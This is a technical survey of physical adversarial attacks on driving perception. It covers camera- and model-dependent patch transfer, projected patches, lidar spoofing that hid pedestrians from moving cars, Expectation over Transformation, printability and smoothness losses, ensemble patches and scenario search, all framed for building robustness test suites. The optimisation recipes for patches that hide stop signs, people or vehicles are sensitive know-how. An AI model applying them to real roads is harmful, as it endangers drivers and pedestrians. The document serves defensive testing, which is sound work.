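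In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four phones. A widely used patch hid a person from the detector YOLOv5 in 35% of the Canon images, 20% of the Sony, Huawei and Samsung images, 10% of the Redmi images and none of the iPhone images. With only 20 images per camera, the smaller differences mean little. But the detector's results for people without patches stayed fairly stable across the cameras, and a patch of random noise never hid anyone. The choice of camera therefore changed the adversarial patch's effect much more than it changed the detection of people without patches.

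The six cameras also had different lenses and sensors, so the photographs alone don't show that processing was responsible. Wei's group tested processing separately by simulating it on a computer. The same patch hid 19.7% of people without the simulated processing and between 22.9% and 38.3% under four different settings, although the group argues that processing naturally weakens attacks. Random noise also hid more people under those settings, but the patch's lead over noise grew from 12 percentage points to between 14 and 23. This may be because some settings make the pattern bolder. An attacker can exploit such differences, as *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) did by tuning attacks to individual camera types.

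The camera can change a patch's effect, so that the patch works through one camera and fails through another in the same place at the same moment. If the camera can save raw sensor data, a tester can process one recording with several settings and run the same detector on each version. Without raw data, the best substitute is to photograph the patch and a random-noise control patch with several cameras in quick succession. In either case, a result from a phone is weak evidence of how the patch would affect a car with a different camera.

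### A different model

A patch exploits features that the surrogate model relies on, but the model in the car may rely on others. Biton's group made a projected patch that cut YOLOv3's confidence in a stop sign by 100%. The same patch cut the newer YOLOv11's confidence by 31% and had no effect on three other detectors. A patch can also affect an untargeted detector more than its target. One that the group built against Faster R-CNN with another method cut that detector's confidence in the stop sign by only 15%, but cut SSD's by 100%.

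This stage is the easiest to isolate if the tester can run both models. The tester records the patched sign once and runs the surrogate and the target on the same frames. If the surrogate misses the sign and the target detects it, the pattern still worked after the physical stages but failed to transfer to the target.

An outside tester usually can't extract frames from a commercial car, but can mount a separate camera behind the windscreen and run the surrogate model on its footage. If the surrogate misses the sign in that footage but the car still stops, the patch probably still works after printing and in the lighting and at the distance of the test. The attack could have failed because of the car's own camera, its model or the rest of the system. For example, some commercial cars remember a sign after losing sight of it, and some robots smooth out sudden changes in motion.

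### Optimising the patch in the real scene

Biton and colleagues argue that designers should avoid these losses by computing the patch in the physical world from the start. Their method, PAPLA, points a projector and a camera at the object. The projector displays a patch, the camera photographs it, and the software uses the detector's response to the photograph to adjust the patch before projecting it again. Each adjustment therefore accounts for the surface, the room light and the camera, so the designer doesn't need to simulate their effects.

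In the laboratory, projecting the patch worked much better than printing it. With a patch designed against YOLOv3, the detector's confidence in a stop sign was 1.00 when the patch was printed and 0 when it was projected. For the model car, confidence was 0.96 with the printed patch and 0.16 with the projected one. Outdoors, with another method and YOLOv4, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign, although the scores fluctuated from one adjustment to the next.

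The researchers compared their projected patches with unlit objects and with printed patches, but had no control using a plain or random pattern from the same projector. The projector's light also spilled beyond the patch, and the combined pixel change was about four times as large as with printed patches. Some of the effect may therefore have come simply from shining a bright light on the object. The effect also varied with surface colour, with confidence falling by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups but by only 45% on a blue one.

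A patch optimised in one scene may also depend on that exact view. Taking the higher score from the stereo camera's two lenses, which sit a short distance apart, raised confidence in the model car from 0.16 to 0.59. PAPLA also needs a stationary object with a solid surface and a clear line of sight. In a test suite, PAPLA is more useful for probing a detector than for producing patches to reuse. If a patch optimised on the spot cannot fool the detector from one fixed position, a printed patch of the same size is unlikely to do so from a moving car.

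### Why the gap runs both ways

Reality does not always weaken a test, as an older experiment shows, so a pass in simulation is not necessarily safe to rely on. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, drove a 1:16-scale electric car around an 11-metre indoor track at up to 5 km/h and built a matching car and track in simulation. They trained three steering networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) twice each, once on 30 real laps and once on 30 simulated laps. All six trained networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the road.

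The researchers then altered the camera images during 642 one-lap runs. Most runs used one of 19 ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog or a change in brightness, at one of five strengths. The rest used an adversarial perturbation, which added a computed pattern to the frames to push the steering left or right. They scored each run from 0, for a lap without failure, to 15, for permanently leaving the track in the first sector. The table compares the scores for each pair of simulated and physical runs.

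| Change to the images | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corruption (285 pairs) | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Adversarial perturbation (36 pairs) | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

Nearly 60% of the pairs matched, but the mismatches went in both directions. With blurred images, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur left the track and did not return in 18 of 50 simulated laps and 36 of 50 physical ones. The adversarial perturbation made Chauffeur fail in 8 of 12 simulated laps but in none of the 12 physical ones. It made DAVE-2 fail every time in both settings, so testing the perturbation on DAVE-2 alone would have shown no difference between them.

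Stocco's team suggests that an adversarial perturbation depends on the predictable pixel values of a simulator, which a real camera doesn't provide. Blur and noise don't need such precision, so they add to the noise already in a real image. The physical car also had less room for error. It took time to respond to steering commands, its throttle varied with friction and battery voltage, and it followed a rougher path than the simulated car. In normal driving, the two cars' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable but their positions on the track differed significantly, which a test of the network's output alone would have missed.

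No adversarial run was worse on the physical car than in simulation, but that does not justify the researchers' conclusion that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. Even on the physical car, they added the perturbation to the images digitally, so it never passed through a printer or a lens, and the experiment did not test the effects of gloss or camera processing. The simulated and physical networks were also trained separately, which may explain part of the difference in results. Even if simulation never understated the danger, a developer who relied on it would have spent time fixing eight Chauffeur failures that did not occur on the physical car.

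Simulation helped the team decide which physical tests to run. The simulated car completed 86 altered laps without failure, but the physical car failed on 25 of them. If the team had physically tested only the laps in which the simulated network was more uncertain about its steering, it would have run 44 fewer tests and missed 4 of the 25 failures.

### Lidar attacks at driving speed

Lidar attacks involve no printing, but they also depend on laboratory assumptions. An attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to create false points or erase real ones. An attack that changes the sensor's data may still not change what the software detects. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) replayed pulses known to create false points, but the driving software Baidu Apollo reported no obstacle. A real vehicle about 7 m away produced many more points over a much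 wider angle than the attack did.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) examined the assumptions behind eight earlier physical studies. Those studies had attacked sensors that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h, from at most 15 m away. None had attacked a vehicle controlled by driving software, and many of their methods relied on the predictable scanning of older lidars. Sato's team built a roadside device that finds a lidar with an infrared camera and keeps lasers aimed at it. They tested the device from up to 110 m away while a person drove a lidar-equipped car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

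With one recent lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time at 60 km/h until the car was 20 m away. A car at that speed needs about 20 m to brake, not counting reaction time. Higher speed did not noticeably weaken the attack, so in this case the laboratory tests with slow targets had not overstated its effect.

Some newer lidars vary the spacing between their pulses so that they can recognise their own reflections. On two of these, the older attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. An adapted version, which avoids overheating the laser by firing only when the lidar is scanning that area, removed 96% to 100%. In the driving test at 60 km/h, the adapted attack gave the following results on one of these lidars. The last two columns are derived from the detection rates that Sato's team reports for runs without an attack.

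| Distance to pedestrian | Attack success rate | Missed without attack | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% | 40 points |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% | −1 point |

At 20 to 30 m the attack added nothing measurable, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time anyway.

Sato's group also attacked a small vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. The vehicle crashed into an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h, whereas without the attack it had stopped 7 m short. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. These tests used an older lidar, and the site was too small for faster runs. No single test therefore combined high speed, a newer lidar and real driving software. All the driving took place on a flat, straight road with the lidar's height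 known in advance, and the researchers note that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

### The 2026 reports of strong transfer

Two papers from 2026 report that their patterns keep most of their effect in the physical world. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, computed a camouflage for a whole car using four detectors as surrogates. In simulation, they varied the distance from 5 to 40 m, the lighting, the camera height and the viewing direction. They then printed the camouflage on matte film and wrapped it around a 1:18-scale model car. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

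| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 77% | 66% |
| Other convolutional detectors | 82% | 73% |
| Other transformer detectors | 80% | 71% |

The camouflage lost only 9 to 11 points, and it fooled unfamiliar detectors slightly more often than it fooled the surrogates. Its smoothness seems to help. When Liu's group removed the penalty on abrupt colour changes, success in simulation fell by about 13 points or more, which fits the earlier account of how fine detail disappears.

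The physical result is harder to interpret because Liu's group varied the angle, distance and surroundings but reported only one overall rate for each group of detectors. They don't give the physical distances, the number of photographs or how often the detectors missed the model car without camouflage. A 1:18 model at 2.2 m looks as large as a full-size car at 40 m, so the test involved almost none of the air between a real car and a distant camera. The study is good evidence that a pattern can still work after printing, photography and a change of detector together. It doesn't establish the conditions in which a full-size version would work, and it didn't test a driving system.

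*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, a patch computed with two surrogate detectors. In digital tests on a standard set of photographs, AdvAD reduced the average precision of a third detector, SSD, to 32%, compared with 52% for a plain white control patch and 57% for a grey one. The pattern therefore did more than cover part of the object. But average precision also falls when a detector draws extra boxes around an object it has found. Wei and colleagues compared two patches and found that the one that reduced average precision more hid fewer people.

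In its physical tests, Zhu's group photographed printed images and placed printed patches in indoor and outdoor scenes with different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. The group describes the success rates as consistently high but gives no rates, distances or number of runs, only example pictures. Those pictures show that the patch can work on a real object. A team could reasonably include AdvAD among its candidate artifacts but would have to measure the attack gain itself, using its own camera and a plain patch of the same size as a control.

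## Building physical examples that survive printing and cameras

A patch designer can simulate printing, distance, light and the camera while computing a patch, and look for a pattern that still works under those conditions. Published methods usually average over many simulated views and penalise colours that don't print and fine detail that cameras don't record. Some also use several surrogate models at once. The settings for each technique affect what a tester can conclude when the finished patch fails.

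### Averaging over simulated views

Athalye's picture of a cat kept its effect because he had searched over many sizes and rotations at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this approach into a general method called Expectation over Transformation. For a patch meant to hide a stop sign, one round of the calculation has five steps:

1. Pick a street scene at random, along with a viewing angle, a size for the sign in the picture and a lighting level.
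2. Render the patch on the sign as it would look under those conditions.
3. Run the surrogate detector on the picture and compute the loss, which here is a number that is high when the detector still finds the sign.
4. Do the same for a batch of other random views and average the losses.
5. Calculate how each pixel of the patch affects that average, and change all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.

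The program repeats this thousands of times with new views, so the pattern cannot depend on the details of any one picture. Step 5 requires white-box access to the surrogate. PAPLA, the projector method, uses photographs of the real scene instead of rendered views.

The original version was for classifiers. It searches for the altered image *x*′ that maximises

E[ log P(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ], with *t* drawn at random from *T*.

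Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ is the altered image, and *y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. A transformation *t* is one simulated change of view, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and *T* is the full range of transformations and how often each occurs. The classifier receives *t*(*x*′) and assigns the label *y* a probability P. E is the average over the transformations. The distance *d* measures how different the altered and original images look, and λ sets how heavily the calculation penalises that difference. A tester who doesn't mind people noticing the patch can set λ to zero. To hide an object from a detector, the designer replaces the probability term with the detector's highest score for that object and minimises that score.

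Athalye's team tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, photographing each 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and gave it another wrong label in 31%. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. In simulation, 200 such objects fooled the classifier in 83% of views on average, but some fooled it far less often. A single run of the method can produce a weak patch, so testers should compute several and measure each one.

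### How wide to make the range

The pattern is not guaranteed to work outside *T*. For the printed objects, Athalye's team allowed any rotation, varied the brightness from half to double, and scaled each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3. However, they varied the simulated camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. A stop sign appears four times larger from 10 m than from 40 m, so the turtle result is poor evidence about how patches perform on roads.

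Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch that hides a person from YOLOv2. While computing it, they varied its size, brightness, contrast and rotation (by up to 20 degrees each way) but always placed it at the centre of the person. That range of positions was too narrow, and the patch failed in testing when it sat off-centre. A tester who stuck a patch computed this way slightly too low on a sign could wrongly conclude that the car resists patches in general.

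Making the range too wide also causes problems, because one pattern then has to work in conditions that favour different patterns. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range generally requires a more visible change to the object, and that some ranges are impossible to cover. For example, no pattern survives a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. For a stop sign, computing separate patches for 10 to 20 m and 20 to 40 m may be better than computing a single patch that works poorly in both ranges.

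The distribution of views within the range also matters. If the program samples the sign's width in pixels uniformly between its values at 40 m and 10 m, half of the views come from within 16 m of the sign. If it samples distance uniformly, half come from beyond 25 m. A car travelling at 35 mph has to detect the sign well before 16 m, so sampling by width would train the patch mostly on views that come too late to matter.

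Whether an added transformation appears to help can depend on the measure used. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patches to hide cars from an overhead detector, with and without simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light. In digital tests, the roof patch computed without weather cut the detector's confidence that an object was present by 73%, compared with 54% for the patch computed with weather. They concluded that simulating weather was unnecessary. But the patch computed with weather did more to reduce average precision, an overall score for the detector's accuracy, which fell from 56% to 4.1% with that patch and to 6.0% with the other. The same reversal occurred for all three placements they tried, in both ordinary and weather-altered test pictures. A designer comparing two ranges of transformations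 should use whichever measure is closer to the suite's pass rule, which for most driving systems is whether the detector still reports the object.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Thys and colleagues minimised a total loss with three parts,

*L* = *L*obj + α · *L*nps + β · *L*tv,

where *L*obj is the detector's highest confidence that the picture contains an object, and the weights α and β set how much the other two terms count.

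*L*nps is the non-printability score, which Mahmood Sharif's team introduced in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), a study of attacks on face recognition. For each pixel *p* of the patch, the program finds the nearest colour *c* in a list *C* of printable colours, and then adds up the distances:

*L*nps = Σ min |*p* − *c*|, with the sum over all pixels *p* and the minimum over all colours *c* in *C*.

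Suppose the pattern calls for pure blue, (0, 0, 1) in RGB, and the closest colour the printer can produce is (0.2, 0.25, 0.6). That pixel adds about 0.51 to the score, while a pixel in a printable colour on the list adds nothing.

The designer has to decide where the list of printable colours comes from. A generic list takes no work but may not match the printer. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, followed Sharif's approach. They printed a palette covering a fifth of the digital colour range, photographed it with a phone and reduced the result to 30 colours. Their list therefore includes the effects of the phone's image processing and of the light that day. A flatbed scan records the printer's own output more accurately. Athalye's team used no list and included random colour errors among the transformations, because their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next.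 That approach suits a team whose prints will come from several shops, although the extra variation may require a bolder pattern.

*L*tv is the total variation, which measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ:

*L*tv = Σ √[ (*p*(*i*, *j*) − *p*(*i*+1, *j*))² + (*p*(*i*, *j*) − *p*(*i*, *j*+1))² ],

where *p*(*i*, *j*) is the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. A plain patch scores zero. On a checkerboard, halving the width of the squares roughly doubles the score. The term is there because cameras have trouble capturing sharp differences between adjacent pixels, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) explains.

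Woo and Lee tried seven values of the smoothness weight on strips placed around a car. With no smoothing, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 33%. The cut was 81% at a weight of 1 and 79% at 2.5, but only 54% at 20 and 47% at 40. These were digital tests, so printing cannot explain why the unsmoothed strips did badly. The reason is probably that the software shrinks and rotates the strips to fit the picture, which destroys fine detail. At a weight of 40 the strips were almost a single colour, yet they cut confidence by more than twice as much as random patterns did (21%). A plain patch in a well-chosen colour can evidently lower the detector's confidence substantially.

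Penalty weights copied from another paper may not work. Thys and colleagues add up the penalties over all pixels, while *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) divides the total by the number of pixels. For a patch of 300 by 300 pixels, the same weight is 90,000 times as strong in the first form as in the second. It is safer to try a few values, check their effect on the surrogate, and keep one patch from either side of the best value.

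### Building against several models

When testers can't see inside the system under test, they can compute a patch against several surrogates at once, which researchers call an ensemble. The simplest version averages the losses from all the models. The weakness is that the pattern may improve against whichever model is easiest to fool and neglect the rest. Tan's team addressed this by letting the weights change during the calculation. The program alternates between adjusting the patch *p* to lower the total loss and adjusting the weights *w* to raise it:

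min over *p*, max over *w* of Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ − (γ/2) · ‖*w* − 1/*K*‖².

*L*ᵢ is the loss from model *i*, *K* is the number of models, and the weights add up to 1. Raising the total puts more weight on the models that the patch fools least. The last term keeps the weights closer to equal, and γ sets how strongly. With γ at zero, all the weight goes to the model that is hardest to fool, while a very large γ gives a plain average.

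The adaptive weights made little difference for the pair YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which have similar designs. They mattered more for the pair YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, where five attempts with hand-set weights either failed to settle on a pattern or produced one fitted mainly to one of the two detectors.

The table shows average precision in detecting people in digital tests, where lower numbers mean a stronger patch. The last two columns are for detectors that Tan's team didn't use when computing any of the patches.

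| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 87% | 91% | 95% | 91% |
| Plain blue | 77% | 85% | 88% | 91% | 86% |
| Built on YOLOv2 | 15% | 60% | 61% | 49% | 74% |
| Built on YOLOv3 | 66% | 33% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| Built on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 13% | 29% | 61% | 44% | 72% |
| Built on those two and Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 28% | 45% | 46% | 71% | 75% |

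Using two surrogates instead of YOLOv2 alone improved the patch by only 2 to 5 points on the unfamiliar detectors. The choice of surrogate mattered much more. Against YOLOv4, the patch built on YOLOv2 worked well and the one built on YOLOv3 barely worked. Adding Faster R-CNN as a third surrogate weakened the patch on four of the five detectors, including YOLOv4, where the detector's average precision rose from 44% to 71%. If I didn't know the target's design, I would therefore build separate patches on different model families and treat an ensemble patch as one more candidate.

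Tan and colleagues printed three ensemble patches on T-shirts and photographed people wearing them. At 2 to 4 m, the patch built using YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of 160 images, from YOLOv4 in 31%, and from Faster R-CNN, which was not used to build it, in 16%. At 8 to 10 m, none of the three patches had any effect on YOLOv2. Tan and colleagues report no rates for shirts with a plain or random print, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the adversarial pattern.

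### The 2026 study of printed decals

Non-printability and smoothness scores only discourage a pattern from using colours and details that will be lost. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera ruled out such colours and details while calculating the pattern in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026). Their decals were for the roofs of vehicles seen from a drone almost directly overhead. Most of the models they attacked were segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes around objects.

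The researchers printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and measured the results. The median error was 14.4 on a standard scale of colour difference, where 1 is roughly the smallest difference people can see. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid on average than the requested ones.

They also calculated how much of the pattern's detail the drone's camera could record. The number of patch elements that fit across one image pixel is

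ρ = *R* · *g* / *s*,

where *R* is the number of elements along one side of the patch, *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and *s* is the length of the patch's side. With *R* = 256, *g* = 0.056 m and *s* = 2.0 m, ρ is 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17. Each element is 7.8 mm wide and each pixel covers 56 mm, so a single pixel blends about 51 elements (7.17 squared) into one colour. The patch has 65,536 elements, but its image is only about 36 pixels across, or some 1,300 pixels in all. Stripes narrower than about 56 mm, or seven elements, blur together. The researchers therefore blurred the pattern by a matching amount before each calculation, so that the optimiser couldn't rely on detail the camera would lose.

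The formula also works for road signs. At 20 m, one pixel of the camera in the earlier example covers about 12 mm of the sign, so a 30 cm patch with 300 elements per side has a ρ of about 12 and is 25 pixels across. At 10 m, ρ falls to about 6 and the patch is 50 pixels across. A designer who wants the patch to work from 20 m can draw it in blocks of 12 mm or larger and lose almost no detail that the camera could resolve.

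#### Results by target model

To test the effect of using measured colours, Shrestha's team computed two kinds of decal with the same 17 settings. One kind used colours spaced evenly across the full digital range, and the other used only colours the printer had reproduced. The team ran each calculation three times from different random starts and tested the decals in simulation on 2,534 views of three vehicles that the calculation had not used. A control decal of the same size, with an ordinary cargo marking, showed how much of the effect came from having any object on the roof. The table gives average attack success rates for some of the models, measured as the share of views in which the model missed a vehicle it had found without a decal.

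| Model | Type | Control decal | Full digital colours | Measured colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmentation from a text prompt | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| FCOS | Detector | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

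Restricting the decal to printable colours made it stronger against some models and weaker against others. The largest gain was 12.0 percentage points, on DeepLabv3-R101. That model found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal, so its result covers far fewer views than the others. Against CLIPSeg, the decal became weaker by the same amount. The printable colours were clearly stronger against three of the six ordinary segmentation models, while the results for the other three overlapped between runs. In the first run alone, the printable colours were stronger against all six, which is a good reason not to rank two patches on one run each.

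The optimised decals had little effect on detectors. They raised the miss rate of each of the four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points compared with the control, an ordinary cargo marking. Between half and nine-tenths of the detectors' failures also occurred with the control, so without it, testers would have wrongly attributed most of the failures to the attack.

#### Testing the obvious explanation

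The measured colours may have helped on some models because they were duller and fewer, which pushes the optimiser towards broad, simple patterns that survive at a distance. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with eleven more decals on SegFormer-B0. With eight colours, the success rate was 15.1% at the measured vividness, 14.2% at nearly twice that and 10.3% at half. Palettes of 3, 5, 8, 16 and 32 colours gave 11.0%, 11.9%, 15.1%, 10.7% and 12.6%, with no trend.

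They then made three random palettes with the same number of colours, the same lightness and about the same vividness as the measured set, changing only the hues. Those decals succeeded in 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of views. The hues therefore mattered more than the number of colours or their vividness, though nobody knows why the measured hues suited this model. The team computed each palette's decal only once and tested one model, so differences of less than about 4 points could be chance. A designer can't tell from a colour chart alone whether a printer will make a decal more or less effective, and has to test the printed palette on the surrogate.

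#### What limits a reusable decal

A decal in a test suite has to work on more than one picture, and Shrestha's team found that such a decal was much less effective than one made for a single picture. They computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 overhead views. Each made the model miss its vehicle and, on average, erased 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. The decal meant for all vehicles made the model miss 42% of the same 24 and erased only 3% of the pixels outside the decal. The single-picture calculation also left out random views and printing errors, so the comparison overstates how much effectiveness is lost to reuse alone. Still, a successful attack on one picture is very weak evidence that a reusable decal will work.

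One model, UPerNet-Swin-T, appeared robust because the optimization of the decal had failed. The decal computed against this model fooled it in 0.5% of views, about the same as the control, but the loss had risen during optimization when it should have fallen. After the researchers changed the loss and the way the program chose colours, the rate rose to 5.9%. Before concluding that a target resists an attack, a tester should check that the loss fell and that the patch fools the surrogate model it was computed against.

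#### The physical test

The team put scaled-down decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed the models with and without them. Shrinking the vehicle and the camera distance by the same factor keeps the vehicle's size in pixels the same. In 21 pairs of photographs, the equivalent altitude fell within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 42 of these photographs, with or without the decal.

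Zero successes in 21 is consistent with a true rate of up to 13.3%, at 95% confidence. The simulated rate used for comparison was 12.1%, so the test detected no transfer but could not rule out that the decals worked as well as in simulation. The 13.3% limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position once raises the limit to about 35%. The test also covered only a detector, and in simulation the decals had barely beaten the control on that kind of model. The segmentation model found the toy vehicles in just 5 of the 24 undecorated photographs, too few to test. A team planning a test with scale models should first check that the system recognises the models without any patch.

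### Choosing a mix of artifacts

Keeping only the strongest of many computed patches is a risky way to fill a suite, because the strongest patch on one model can be mediocre on another, as happened with both the T-shirt patches and the decals. The system under test is usually a model the designer has never seen. Patches chosen on a single surrogate may all exploit the same weakness, and if the car doesn't share it, they will all fail.

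A suite also needs some artifacts of middling strength, which fool the car on some approaches but not others, to show whether a software update made the car better or worse. Testers cannot detect a decline with an artifact that already fools the car on every approach, or an improvement with one that never works.

The set has to include simple artifacts, such as patches of random noise, because they often have an effect on their own. Thys and colleagues found that a random-noise patch hid 13% of the people YOLOv2 had detected, compared with 74% for their best patch. In Woo and Lee's tests, a random patch on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, most of the drop the optimised patches achieved.

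For the stop sign, a reasonable starting set would be:

| Artifact | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Clean sign | Gives the benign baseline |
| Plain patch in the computed patch's average colour | Shows the effect of covering part of the sign |
| Random pattern with the same colours and block size | Shows the effect of any busy pattern |
| Ordinary stickers, spray paint or tape | Covers tampering that takes no skill |
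| Patch built on one surrogate for 10 to 20 m | Likely to be strong within a narrow range |
| Patch built on a different family of model for 20 to 40 m | Looks for a different weakness, early enough to affect braking |
| Ensemble patch for the whole approach | Likely to be weaker but to work in more conditions |
| Published patch from another group | Avoids relying only on the team's own methods |

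All the patches should be the same size and material and go in the same place on the sign, so that only the pattern differs. The team should also keep the digital file, the surrogate models, the range of transformations and a scan of each print, because a replacement from another printer may behave differently. Weak artifacts are worth keeping if they are easy to run, because a random pattern that has no effect on the current software may still cause errors in the next version.

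## Finding hard situations for driving and robot decisions

A car can detect everyone on the road and still hit someone if it misjudges where they are going or keeps changing its plan. To test decisions, engineers often need difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stopping halfway across the road or a driver cutting in too close, more than difficult objects. They can look for these situations with scenario search, which involves simulating many variations and keeping the ones that go badly.

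### How scenario search works

Suppose a car is turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road it is about to enter. The tester describes variations of this situation with a few parameters, such as when the pedestrian sets off and how long they pause partway. The tester also writes the safety rule as a score, so that a near miss scores lower than a run where the car keeps well clear. A program simulates many combinations of parameter values and scores each run. The tester groups similar low-scoring runs and picks a few from each group to repeat with a real car.

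The description can be a short computer program. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses Scenic, a language in which the tester gives each parameter a range and a probability distribution. OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry language, lets the tester state what should happen without specifying how. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of overtaking, where one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another and finishes 5 to 10 m ahead in the same lane. ROADLOGIC finds a sequence of moves that fits the description and turns it into paths that simulated cars can drive.

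Random sampling is the simplest way to search. Other methods use earlier scores to choose the next values, which saves time when failures are rare but can find the same failure repeatedly. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) argues that most methods search only for the single worst case, when testers need a variety of risky patterns. Grouping the failures shows whether a search has found that variety. If thirty failures have the same cause, they count as one finding, and a suite needs only one or two of them.

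### Turning a safety rule into a score

A simple pass or fail gives a search little to work with, because nearly every run passes. Temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must hold over time, offers a finer measure. Fremont and colleagues required the distance between the car and the pedestrian to stay above 2.5 m throughout the run. The robustness score ρ is the smallest margin by which the car kept to this rule:

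ρ = min over *t* of [ dist(*t*) − 2.5 ].

The table shows two invented runs, with distances in metres.

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 9.0 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Run B | 9.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | −0.3 |

In run A the car kept to the rule with 0.6 m to spare, and in run B it broke the rule by 0.3 m. A search that has found run A can try similar values and see whether the score drops below zero.

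Some rules require something to happen at least once, and for these the score is the largest margin instead of the smallest. At a stop sign, for example, the car's speed might have to fall below 0.1 m/s at some point before the line, so ρ is the maximum of 0.1 − *v*(*t*) over that stretch. If the car slows only to 0.8 m/s and rolls through, ρ is −0.7. When two rules must both hold, the combined score is the lower of the two. The tester then has to put metres and metres per second on a common scale, or the search may concentrate on whichever rule produces larger numbers.

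The score also depends on what the tester measures. Fremont's team measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 m behind the front bumper but 0.95 m from the side. A pedestrian 2.4 m from the centre therefore has about 0.3 m of clearance in front of the car and about 1.4 m beside it, but the score is −0.1 in both cases. As a result, the team found that some runs with negative scores were not near-collisions.

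### The hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum

Fremont and colleagues carried out the whole process with a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu Apollo, from simulation to track tests at GoMentum Station in Concord, California. They scanned part of the site with lidar and cameras and built a digital copy of it in the simulator.

In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car starts moving, walks 4 to 7 m, and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds before continuing. The researchers chose the start delay, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation as parameters because the track equipment could reproduce them.

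They simulated 1,294 random combinations, and the car broke the 2.5 m rule in about 26 (2%) of them. Most of the failures formed one cluster in which the pedestrian stopped after a fairly short walk. Others occurred when the pedestrian set off late, but the team left those out because they were harder to stage. The failures followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

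The team used these results to choose seven cases for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three marginal ones and two safe ones. The marginal cases had passed in simulation, but cases with similar parameter values had failed, so a small timing error on the track might cause a failure. For the safe cases, all cases with similar parameter values were also safe.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
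|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
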